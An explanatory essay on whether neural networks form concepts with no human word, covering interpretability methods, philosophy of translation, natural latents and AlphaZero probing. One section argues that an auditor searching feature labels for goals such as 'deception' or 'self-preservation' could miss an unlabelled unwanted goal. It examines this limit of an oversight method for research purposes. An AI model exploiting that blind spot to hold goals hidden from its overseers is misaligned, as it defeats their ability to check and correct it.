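# Human Vocabularies and Concepts Without a Human Counterpart in Neural Networks

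## What a concept inside a network is and how it gets a human label

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training, not a programmer, determines a network's inner workings by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Researchers then have to find out what the network computes. They look for structure inside it and describe that structure in human words, saying for example that one part responds to French text and another to a threatened king in chess. It is an open question whether they could recognise a concept this way if people have no word for it or could not learn it. The usual starting example is a single move in a board game.

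On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. This is a shoulder hit, a shape Go players know well but normally play closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting on air, called it "a very surprising move" and could not tell whether it was good or bad, according to Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo*. Lee left the room for five minutes, then studied the board for ten more. A viewer recalls in the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37* that Redmond placed the stone on his demonstration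 board and then moved it somewhere else, assuming that someone had entered the move incorrectly.

DeepMind's founder, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move was decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind says the move "upended centuries of traditional wisdom".

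Move 37 mattered less to the game than its reputation suggests. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, writes in the *What was so great about Move 37* thread that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes around move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. Lee told reporters that he had not felt ahead at any point, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), so it is hard to attribute the result to one move. Rarity alone also does not make a move inhuman, since Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's own move 78 in game four, the only game he won.

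KataGo's developer reports that a recent version of its network puts about 25% of its probability on move 37 before any search ahead. That is 2,500 times Google's figure for people, though the two numbers come from different systems, years apart, so only the rough size of the ratio is meaningful. The developer also argues that such a move is not found by brute calculation, and that probably nobody could usefully explain it in words. Even after the correction, the example is worth keeping because those two remarks describe a judgement that a network makes routinely and that professionals in 2016 neither shared nor could put into words.

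A move is only the network's output. We can see from it that AlphaGo and the professionals ranked the same point on the board differently, but not what inside the network led to its ranking. To identify a concept, we have to look at the numbers the network computes between the input and the output.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. One late layer of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor for chess and other games, produces 16,384 activations for each chess position (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). One can treat these activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where the arithmetic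 is the same as with three axes.

A direction in that space is a fixed list of weights, one per neuron. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply each of the activation's numbers by the matching weight and add the results. If the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers treat as one variable in the network's computation. A high reading means the feature is present in the input.

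Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. In the ideal image classifier that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe in *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer with n dimensions representing many more than n features. At most n directions in such a layer can be at right angles to each other, so the network stores features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited damage as long as the features seldom occur together. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of detectors for dogs, cats and giraffes, which are seldom needed together because few photographs show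 more than one of these animals.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks, using artificial training data so that they knew the true features in advance. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same number of neurons, and the change was abrupt. They write that it remains "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

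Researchers define "feature" in different ways. In a forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, the poster complains that researchers expect networks to form features that match the way people process images and text, without saying why they should. The poster cites a working definition from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic: a feature is something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This definition doesn't refer to people, but it also doesn't specify what sort of thing that would be. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) instead states the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks store properties as directions, for "interpretable properties" such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". This version of the hypothesis doesn't cover properties that no human could describe, so such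 a property wouldn't contradict it.

A definition of a concept should leave open whether every concept in a network has a human counterpart. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. On this view, a concept is a reusable piece of information that a person or a network can apply, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

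### Finding structure, then describing it

Researchers have two main ways of getting from activations to features, and they differ in where the words come in.

Probing starts with a human label, such as "French". A researcher collects, say, a thousand sentences in French and a thousand in other languages, records the network's activations for each, and trains a simple model to tell the two groups apart. This model is usually a weighted sum with a threshold, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Because the researcher chooses the label in advance, a probe cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

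A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) both trace the interest in this kind of method to the work on superposition: if a layer packs in more features than it has neurons, then the dictionary should have more entries than the layer has neurons. In one formula:

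**a** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₖ**d**ₖ + **e**

Here **a** is the activation, each **d** is a dictionary entry (a direction), each f is the strength of that entry for this input, and **e** is the error, the difference between **a** and the sum. For any one input, nearly all the f's are zero.

Take a layer with three neurons and a dictionary with four entries: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Some input produces the activation (3.2, 4.1, 2.0). The SAE can write it as

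(3.2, 4.1, 2.0) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) + (0.2, 0.1, 0)

with two entries on, two off, and a small error. (Researchers call what dictionaries leave out in this way dark matter.) An exact solution exists as well: 3.2 times the first entry, plus 4.1 times the second, plus 2 times the third, with no error at all. But that takes three entries. A typical SAE's training penalises error and also penalises the use of many or strong entries, so the two-entry version wins. Behind the penalty is an assumption that only a few of the network's own variables are active at once. It may well be a good assumption, but the activations themselves do not force it on anyone.

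This calculation contains no words, and the fourth entry is three numbers. To label it, a person or a language model looks at the inputs where the entry is strongest and writes down what they seem to have in common. If they are all recipes, the label is "cooking".

Either step can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the fourth entry actually responds to instructions for steps that can't be undone. Recipes contain many such steps, and if the strongest examples happen to be recipes, "cooking" will fit every example the labeller saw. The label would then be wrong even though the finding was sound. A good description can also be hard to find. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that improved another network's play, but they write that these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying.

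Labeling can also fail when a suitable human word exists. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero paper, cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of probing examples led to inconsistent conclusions. A method can also miss concepts. Schut and colleagues search only for straight directions and concede that they may overlook concepts that the network represents in some other way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes between features that a linear decoder (a weighted sum) can recover and features in what it calls non-linear superposition.

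A network may have a concept of sarcasm even if a probe fails to find it. Similarly, an SAE entry that no one can describe doesn't necessarily represent a concept that humans lack, since the SAE may have split one ordinary concept into fragments or merged two.

### What only the machine has

Schut and colleagues write H for the human vocabulary, together with the knowledge and abilities that go with it, and M for the machine's equivalent. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. Move 37 is their prominent example of M−H. They complain that most interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap.

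A machine can beat people without having anything in M−H. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set aside computing power and count only the other two. The KataGo developer's remark about calculation is relevant here because we would learn little about concepts from a move that only an enormous search could find.

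H also changes. Go players have a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third line territory and the second line only defeat. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows a game in which AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line, for four points of territory, and later gained a winning advantage. In other games, AlphaGo played an early corner invasion that textbooks had long disparaged, but left out some of the customary exchanges. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official game, and another, Kim Jiseok, had won a tournament game with an AlphaGo variation that most players would not have considered. Some of whatever idea lay behind these moves passed from M−H into the overlap within about a year, so any claim that a concept belongs to M−H should include a date.

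A machine's concept can lack a human counterpart in three ways, and they call for quite different responses.

An *unnamed concept* is one that people can learn but have no word for. For example, two people approaching each other in a corridor may both step aside in the same direction, both correct, and block each other again. English has no ordinary word for this, but anyone who has seen it twice will recognise it the next time.

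A *recombined concept* consists of familiar concepts that the machine combines or weights in a way people do not. For example, a rule for choosing a supermarket queue could combine the number of loose vegetables in the baskets, whether the cashier is standing, and how many customers have not yet taken out a wallet into one weighted score. Each factor is ordinary and a long enough sentence can state the whole rule, but people don't choose queues this way. Many of AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to be recombined concepts, known ideas that it applies against the usual principles.

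An *unlearnable concept* is one that people could not acquire through any teaching. No example of one can succeed, because a reader who could use it to recognise new cases would have learned the concept. At most, there could be indirect evidence, such as a feature that helps a network perform its task but that capable people got no better at recognising after studying many cases. Even that evidence would be weak, since the teaching may have been poor or too short.

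Move 37 looks more like a recombination, since it is a known shape on an unusual line, and humans can probably learn it. It also has something in common with unnamed concepts. KataGo's developer suggests that if today's professionals see such moves differently, this comes mostly from practice with the programs and their feedback, and much less from reasons they could put into words.

### Searching for goals by their labels

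In a board game, a missing word does little harm because the result of the game shows whether the move was good. It matters more when the missing word is for a goal. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a model pursues a goal its developers would not want. She searches a list of the model's labelled features for "deception", "self-preservation" and other worrying terms, but she can find only goals that the labels describe. If the goal is an unnamed concept, the labeller will have written the nearest available word, or nothing. If it is a recombined concept, the list may include all of its components, each of them harmless, but not the combination. If it is an unlearnable concept, no label could be right.

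Schut and colleagues argue that people who distilled patterns from AlphaZero's chess games by hand were still analysing M "through the lens of H", which limited what they could discover. Extending this from chess concepts to goals is an inference, and it gives no reason by itself to think that any model has a goal that the labels cannot express. But if a model did have one, the auditor's search would find nothing, just as it would if the model had no such goal.

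## Could there be concepts that humans cannot express or learn? Philosophical arguments

The auditor has a problem only if a concept can exist without human words for it. Some philosophers have argued that the extreme form of this idea makes no sense, and others that it probably describes our own situation. Most of them were writing about foreign languages, old scientific theories or imaginary creatures. Their arguments bear on whether we could state a concept in the words we already have and whether we could learn it at all, which are two questions that are easy to confuse.

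### Quine: many translations of one word

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who sets out to translate the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. She can work out his word for yes by repeating his own remarks back to him and seeing which word he usually answers with. After enough trials, she finds that whatever prompts him to agree to "Gavagai?" would also prompt her to agree to "Rabbit?". Quine says the two sentences then have the same stimulus meaning.

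This doesn't settle what the word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage. The linguist could point to the ears, then to the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only if she has already translated the local expression for "is the same as".

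Suppose she asks, and the speaker says yes. One manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and the other expression as "is the same as", so his answer means that this is one rabbit. A rival manual uses "rabbit part" and "belongs to the same animal as", so his answer means that the two parts belong to the same animal. His answer fits both manuals. Quine argues that a translator can make such adjustments throughout the language and end up with incompatible manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this a sceptical conclusion, since it implies that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

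Quine's conclusion follows only if speakers' dispositions to respond are all the evidence there is. Dolan (1967) objects that the indeterminacy doesn't follow, because Quine's criteria for judging translation manuals leave out relevant evidence. Quine also deliberately excludes the kind of evidence that interpretability researchers use. He writes that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he wants to study the usage a society teaches, not one person's neural wiring. Someone studying a network does want to know how that particular network works inside. She might find one variable that stays constant while a rabbit moves and another that changes with each part in view, which would be some reason to prefer one manual. This evidence might not be decisive, since she would still have to say what each variable stands for.

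The labeller who wrote "cooking" for a feature that responds to irreversible steps made a more ordinary mistake, which could be found by testing the feature on instructions for wiping a hard disk. Showing a speaker different scenes can't reveal whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", because every scene that contains a rabbit also contains its parts. But the labeller and Quine's linguist both assume that what they are interpreting has concepts like their own. When the linguist settles on "rabbit", Quine says, she is "just taking for granted that the native is enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. She will always arrive at some translation, so having one is weak evidence that the speaker shares her concept.

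### Davidson: no language beyond translation

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the view that people can organise experience through systems of concepts so different that no translation between them is possible. He starts from the premise that if two groups have different conceptual schemes, their languages cannot be translated into each other. He then asks how we could recognise a wholly untranslatable language as a language.

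Davidson concedes that it would be too quick to make translatability part of the definition of a language. He links the two because speech involves many precise beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing exactly that. Davidson argues that we can hardly credit anyone with thoughts this specific unless we can translate their words, so if we can translate nothing, we have no grounds for calling the noises speech.

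A chain of translators wouldn't get around this. Suppose Saturnian translates into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian doesn't translate into English. We would know about Plutonian only because a Saturnian seemed to tell us he was translating it. Davidson thinks we would then begin to doubt our translation of the Saturnian.

We might instead identify an alien scheme by its relation to the world, which relativists describe as organising reality or fitting experience. Davidson answers that nobody can organise a closet without arranging the things in it. To describe how a language organises the world, we need to pick out the things it organises, and then we share at least those concepts with its speakers. He also argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme that fits experience would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

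Davidson denies that we understand truth well enough to make sense of this phrase. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For every sentence of a language, the theory must yield a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the quoted sentence. If we cannot translate a sentence, we cannot write the second half.

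This last step is the most doubtful. Tarski's test limits what we can state about truth in someone else's language. The step depends on the further claim that a sentence cannot be true, or a thought correct, unless we can state the condition under which it is. A reader who rejects that claim can accept everything Davidson says about recognising a language and still believe there are thoughts we could never recognise.

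Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, we conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast stands. According to Davidson, interpretation always works this way, and we have to assume that people are right about most things before we can understand any of what they say. When a difference remains, nothing forces us to attribute it to their concepts rather than their beliefs. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts *radically* different from ours.

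Davidson's argument concerns radically different conceptual schemes. He grants that a language may contain simple predicates that no predicate of another language matches. We can make sense of such local failures because the translation around them succeeds. He was therefore not arguing against the possibility of a single machine concept without a human counterpart. He also rejects the opposite of relativism, the view that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

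### Concepts identified by what they do

Davidson's argument is about what we could recognise by interpreting speech, but researchers don't find features that way. They calculate a direction from a network's activations, then increase or decrease the activation along it. If this reliably changes the outputs, the direction plays some part in how the network works, whether or not anyone can describe it. There is similar evidence for Schut and colleagues' AlphaZero concepts, which were hard to label but improved another network's play.

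A defender of Davidson could reply that the researchers have found a cause, which need not be a concept. A bolt in an engine also has effects, but it doesn't stand for anything. To call a direction a concept *of* something, we have to say what it is a concept of, which again requires interpretation.

This reply has merit, but how much it achieves depends on the definition of a concept. If a concept is a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, researchers can demonstrate that they have found one by showing that a learner does better with it, even before anyone can state its content. But this test relies on the researchers and the network sharing the same board, rules and definition of winning, so it reveals a local failure of translation of the kind Davidson accepts. His argument still counts against the bolder claim that all of a network's concepts might be alien, because without a shared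 task we could not tell whether a learner was doing better.

The reply is also stronger for goals, because Davidson thinks we cannot attribute beliefs, desires and intentions without interpretation. On his view, we could find a variable that steers a network's behaviour and still have no grounds for saying what its goals are.

### Nagel and McGinn: minds with limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accuses Davidson of idealism, the view that what exists depends on what minds like ours can think. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel attacks as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. Counting as one of us means having mental capacities that are not significantly superior or inferior to Nagel's.

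Nagel's counterexample starts with people who permanently have a mental age of nine. They can talk and know many things, but they can't come to understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Nagel then imagines a species for which this is normal, in a world without us. Electricity and magnetism would still behave as the equations describe, so that world would contain truths that none of its inhabitants could conceive. Finally, he imagines beings who are to us as we are to that species. They could correctly say that some things are beyond us, and this would be true even if they didn't exist.

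In this example, the nine-year-olds' language translates into part of ours, but much of ours has no translation into theirs. When Davidson introduces total and partial failures of translation, he remarks in parentheses that he will neglect possible asymmetries, and Nagel's case is one. If the nine-year-olds went through Davidson's argument, they might rightly conclude that they couldn't identify the concepts they lacked, but they would be wrong to conclude that there were none. They might even have indirect evidence that such concepts exist, since they could see that our radios work.

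The weaker part of Nagel's argument is the step from the nine-year-olds to us. We know that they lack certain concepts because we have them, but nobody can identify what we lack in the same way. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can reach any concept, given enough time, paper and help from others. Nagel's case doesn't rule this out, but it shows that the claim needs its own argument. The answer also depends heavily on whether "could conceive" means within an afternoon, within a lifetime, or after several centuries of mathematics.

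*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp a property that a rat cannot, and a property is no less real because some minds are closed to it. McGinn argues that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He says that through introspection we are aware of our experiences but not of the brain, and that through the senses we perceive the brain only as an object in space. He adds that inference from what we perceive will never lead us to the concept we need.

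The claim about inference is contestable, since physicists arrived at the concept of curved spacetime from observations that look nothing like it. Even if McGinn is right, his reasons are specific to consciousness. They give us no reason to expect that humans are cognitively closed to a concept that a network has formed from chess positions, all of which we can see.

Size is a more plausible obstacle to learning a network's concepts. Suppose a network sorts cases by a weighted sum of ten thousand quantities, none of which can be left out. A person could print the whole formula and apply it to one case by hand in a few days, but nobody could hold it in mind and use it to recognise a new case. We would have expressed the concept completely without anyone learning it, at least if learning a concept means being able to apply it without consulting the formula.

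### Kuhn: learning without translating

Conversely, people can learn a concept that they can't express in the language they started with. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had borrowed the word "incommensurability" from mathematics twenty years earlier. They used it for successive scientific theories in which terms such as "force" and "mass" had changed meaning, so that nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

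Davidson objects that Kuhn brilliantly describes what things were like before a scientific revolution using post-revolutionary language, which he could not do if the old ideas were really untranslatable. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* distinguishes interpreting an old theory in a later language, which is possible and essential, from translating the theory into that language, which is neither. A historian can use modern English to teach readers the old vocabulary, but she can't replace each old sentence with a modern one that means the same.

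People rarely learn a scientific term from a definition. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* illustrates this with "force" in Newton's mechanics. A student meets the term through examples such as muscular effort and a stretched spring. She also needs examples of motion without a force, but her intuitions mislead her here. Children think that a thrown ball moves under a force and that a falling stone or a spinning top doesn't, but for Newton a force acts in all three cases. Only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs no force, and one can see that directly only in interplanetary space. Kuhn remembers a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to convey the idea.

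Students learn "mass", in its quantitative Newtonian sense, together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration. They learn from the law how bodies move and, at the same time, how to apply the word. They can't master "mass" before "force", because each depends on the other. Different students can learn the terms from different examples and still understand each other perfectly.

In Kuhn's view, Quine's linguist is learning a language. If she succeeds, she will be bilingual, but she may still be unable to translate what she has learned into English. Kuhn complains that much philosophical discussion assumes we can translate whatever we can learn. He even suggests that most of Quine's arguments would equally support the opposite conclusion, that there is often no translation that fits rather than infinitely many.

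One could object that the bilingual linguist can add the foreign word to English. Kuhn answers that such additions have to stay strictly separate from the rest of the vocabulary, reserved for a special purpose, so the result is a peculiar sort of English. This dispute matters little for the question of missing concepts, because either way the linguist has learned a concept for which she previously had no word. The limits of expression also change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later emphasised that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory had been introduced.

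Kuhn's view allows for many unnamed concepts but gives little support to the idea that some concepts are unlearnable. He believes that a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, given enough imagination and effort. But all his cases involve people learning from other people, and we can't assume that the same holds for a network's concepts. His account of "force" and "mass" also suggests a problem with labelling features one at a time, as researchers usually do. If some of a network's concepts depend on each other as Newton's do, each label could be inadequate even though a person could learn the whole group from well-chosen examples.

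### Goodman: words nobody would think of using

Nelson Goodman invented a concept, *grue*, that is easy to express and learn but that nobody would come up with in ordinary life. The standard version, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), depends on a chosen future time, such as the start of 2050. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

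Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations differ on emeralds first examined after 2050, which everyone expects to be green.

Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduces a partner, *bleen*, which applies to things examined before 2050 if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so her definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman thinks we prefer "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions, but have not used "grue" in this way.

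A person who labels a feature from its strongest examples is much like someone looking at a tray of emeralds. Many descriptions fit all the examples, and she will pick one made of entrenched words. If the feature follows some grue-like rule, she has the vocabulary to state the rule but no reason to think of it. Her situation is still better than the one with the rabbit parts, because a grue-like rule and the obvious label give different results for some inputs, and testing those inputs would expose the mistake.

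We can't infer from Goodman's argument how often networks learn such rules. If entrenchment is the right explanation, though, some networks might learn them more often than others. A language model trains on text in which people have used "green" billions of times and "grue" hardly ever outside philosophy. A network that learns a game only by playing against itself gets no such evidence about which categories people prefer.

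### Explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithmic structure of neural networks that generalise, meaning networks that also do well on cases outside their training data. They call this conjecture the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the algorithm that its internal parts carry out, and they argue that this project is intractable without the principle.

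If they are right about that, researchers have a good reason to adopt the principle as a working assumption, but not evidence that it is true. Its restriction to networks that generalise makes it somewhat plausible. A network that has only memorised its training cases may contain nothing simpler than a long list, whereas one that handles new cases has probably picked up some regularity, which allows a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves see explanations that compress as a potential solution to the problem of interpretability. But a short description isn't always one that its reader can understand, as with Maxwell's equations, which take only a few lines but which Nagel's nine-year-olds can't grasp.

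The principle doesn't require people to already have the words. Ayonrinde's companion paper in the same series proposes methods for teaching machine concepts to people, which would be pointless if our existing vocabulary were enough. Unnamed and recombined concepts are therefore compatible with explanatory optimism, and the principle is at risk only if a network's algorithm depends on a concept that humans can't learn. Whether that happens depends partly on who counts as "human". A person with a pencil might be unable to learn a concept that a research community with computers and fifty years would learn. The principle is more believable if it refers to the community, but then it is very hard to refute, because its defenders can explain a failure by saying that the researchers need more time.

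## Do networks converge on human concepts? Predictions and measurements

Philosophical arguments leave room for machine concepts that people lack, but give little idea of how common they are. Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, expect networks to learn much the same concepts as people because both learn from the same world. Others expect very different concepts, at least in systems more capable than people. Several groups have since looked for human concepts inside chess programs, and others have compared language models with each other and with people.

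### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses Quine's problem that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. It asks when an agent can be certain that its own internal variable is a function of another agent's, without knowing what the other agent's variable is.

Suppose a tank of water contains 1,000 thermometers, each off by about one degree in a random direction. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the readings but may explain them differently. Each explanation uses a *latent*, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent is the water's temperature. If we divide the thermometers into two batches of 500, her latent meets two conditions.

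*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the batches have in common. If the first batch reads high, we expect the second to read high too, but only because both are in the same warm water. Once we know that the water is at 20 degrees, the first batch gives us no further help in predicting the second, since all that remains is each thermometer's own error. The latent screens the batches off from one another:

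P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches and Λ is the latent.

*Redundancy* means that we could recover the latent from either batch alone. The average of 500 readings with errors of about one degree is off by roughly 1/√500, or 0.045 degrees, so both batches give almost the same temperature. A single thermometer would be too imprecise, so it helps to group the readings. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two sets of 500.

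A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Bob's latent only has to meet the first. It must contain any information that the two batches share, or it wouldn't account for everything they have in common. Both batches contain the temperature, so his latent does too. He might think in Fahrenheit, or use a variable that mixes the temperature with the colour of the tank. He could even use the 500 readings of the first batch as his latent. This satisfies mediation because once we fix the first batch, it can no longer vary together with the second. In every case, Alice could calculate the temperature from Bob's latent.

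Alice needs redundancy because Bob is free to use either batch as his latent. She can be certain of a translation only if each batch alone is enough to recover her latent. If we assume nothing more about Bob, only natural latents guarantee a translation.

The conditions seldom hold exactly, but the theorem also covers cases where they hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two results usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair. Given one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other batch's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a completely unknown yes-or-no answer. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

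Now let Alice be a network and Bob a person. Suppose the network's concept is a natural latent over some observations, and the person predicts those observations equally well and has variables that account for the links between them. Then the network's concept is a function of the person's. A concept without a human counterpart would have to break one of these assumptions. It might not be a natural latent, like a crack in one thermometer, which affects only that thermometer's reading. Or people might not predict the observations as well as the network does. AlphaZero judges chess positions better than any grandmaster, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concepts behind that advantage have human counterparts. It can still apply to things that both predict equally well.

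The guarantee also doesn't ensure that Bob has a concept of temperature. His 500 readings determine the temperature, but he might never have thought of averaging them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard. A network's concept could therefore be a function of human concepts and still have no human name or combine those concepts differently than people do. If the function is complicated enough, people might not be able to learn it.

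The theorem also does not prove that a trained network will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that it will: a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep that variable. They also point out that babies learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that the babies had already picked out most of the things a word could refer to.

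### Predictions of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects much less overlap. In point 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons why he expects AI smarter than people to be fatal, he writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He applies this even to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks that even if we could see past the model's numbers, we would probably find nothing that translates well into human thinking. He cites no measurements for this.

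In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess about the source of the disagreement is that Yudkowsky rejects the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, roughly the idea that a wide variety of minds in the same environment converge on the same concepts. Yudkowsky's comment on the post is more moderate than point 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is the concept "easy to understand". People judge this partly by effort, but an AI may have nothing like effort, and may instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

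Yudkowsky counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts. If he is right, concepts that bear on goals are more likely to lack a counterpart than concepts of physics or chess. A commenter replies that human values influence what people do, so an AI that predicts people well should represent those values fairly explicitly. Wentworth's own reply distinguishes having a concept from thinking with it, which the debate had conflated. An AI might have a concept of what people find easy to understand, because it helps to predict people, without using that concept in its own thinking as people do. Finding the concept with a probe would show that the AI had the information, but not that it thought in those terms.

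Another commenter believes that an AI that predicts much more accurately than we do would need different concepts to do so. If so, the theorem does not cover the most worrying cases, because it assumes equal predictions.

A third position is that the answer depends on a model's capability. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, published in 2019, Evan Hubinger describes a curve that Chris Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, used to draw to show how easy models are to interpret as they become stronger. Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. The concepts become clearer with more capacity, and Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this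 to continue until around human level, after which the concepts are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Hubinger warns that this is his interpretation, but Olah replied in the comments that it was pretty accurate. When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, would fall on the curve, Olah gave an answer he called wild speculation. He thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. On the falling part of the curve, he expects abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who internalises them but take more and more work to understand. "Alien" here means hard to learn, and most of the concepts he has in mind would be unnamed or recombined. He had met mild cases himself when studying image classifiers, which taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

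There is little evidence for the rising part of the curve. Daniel Filan objects in the same comments that the concepts of better image classifiers only seem close to human ones, because nobody knew in enough detail how the networks construct them. He adds that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People have concepts that others easily understand, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the wiring of a brain.

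### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test of these predictions because it plays chess better than any person and learned entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts found inside it were not copied from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes for concepts that a computer can calculate from a chess position. They programmed 116 of these themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops, and took the others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation contains human ideas such as king safety, mobility and material (the total value of the pieces).

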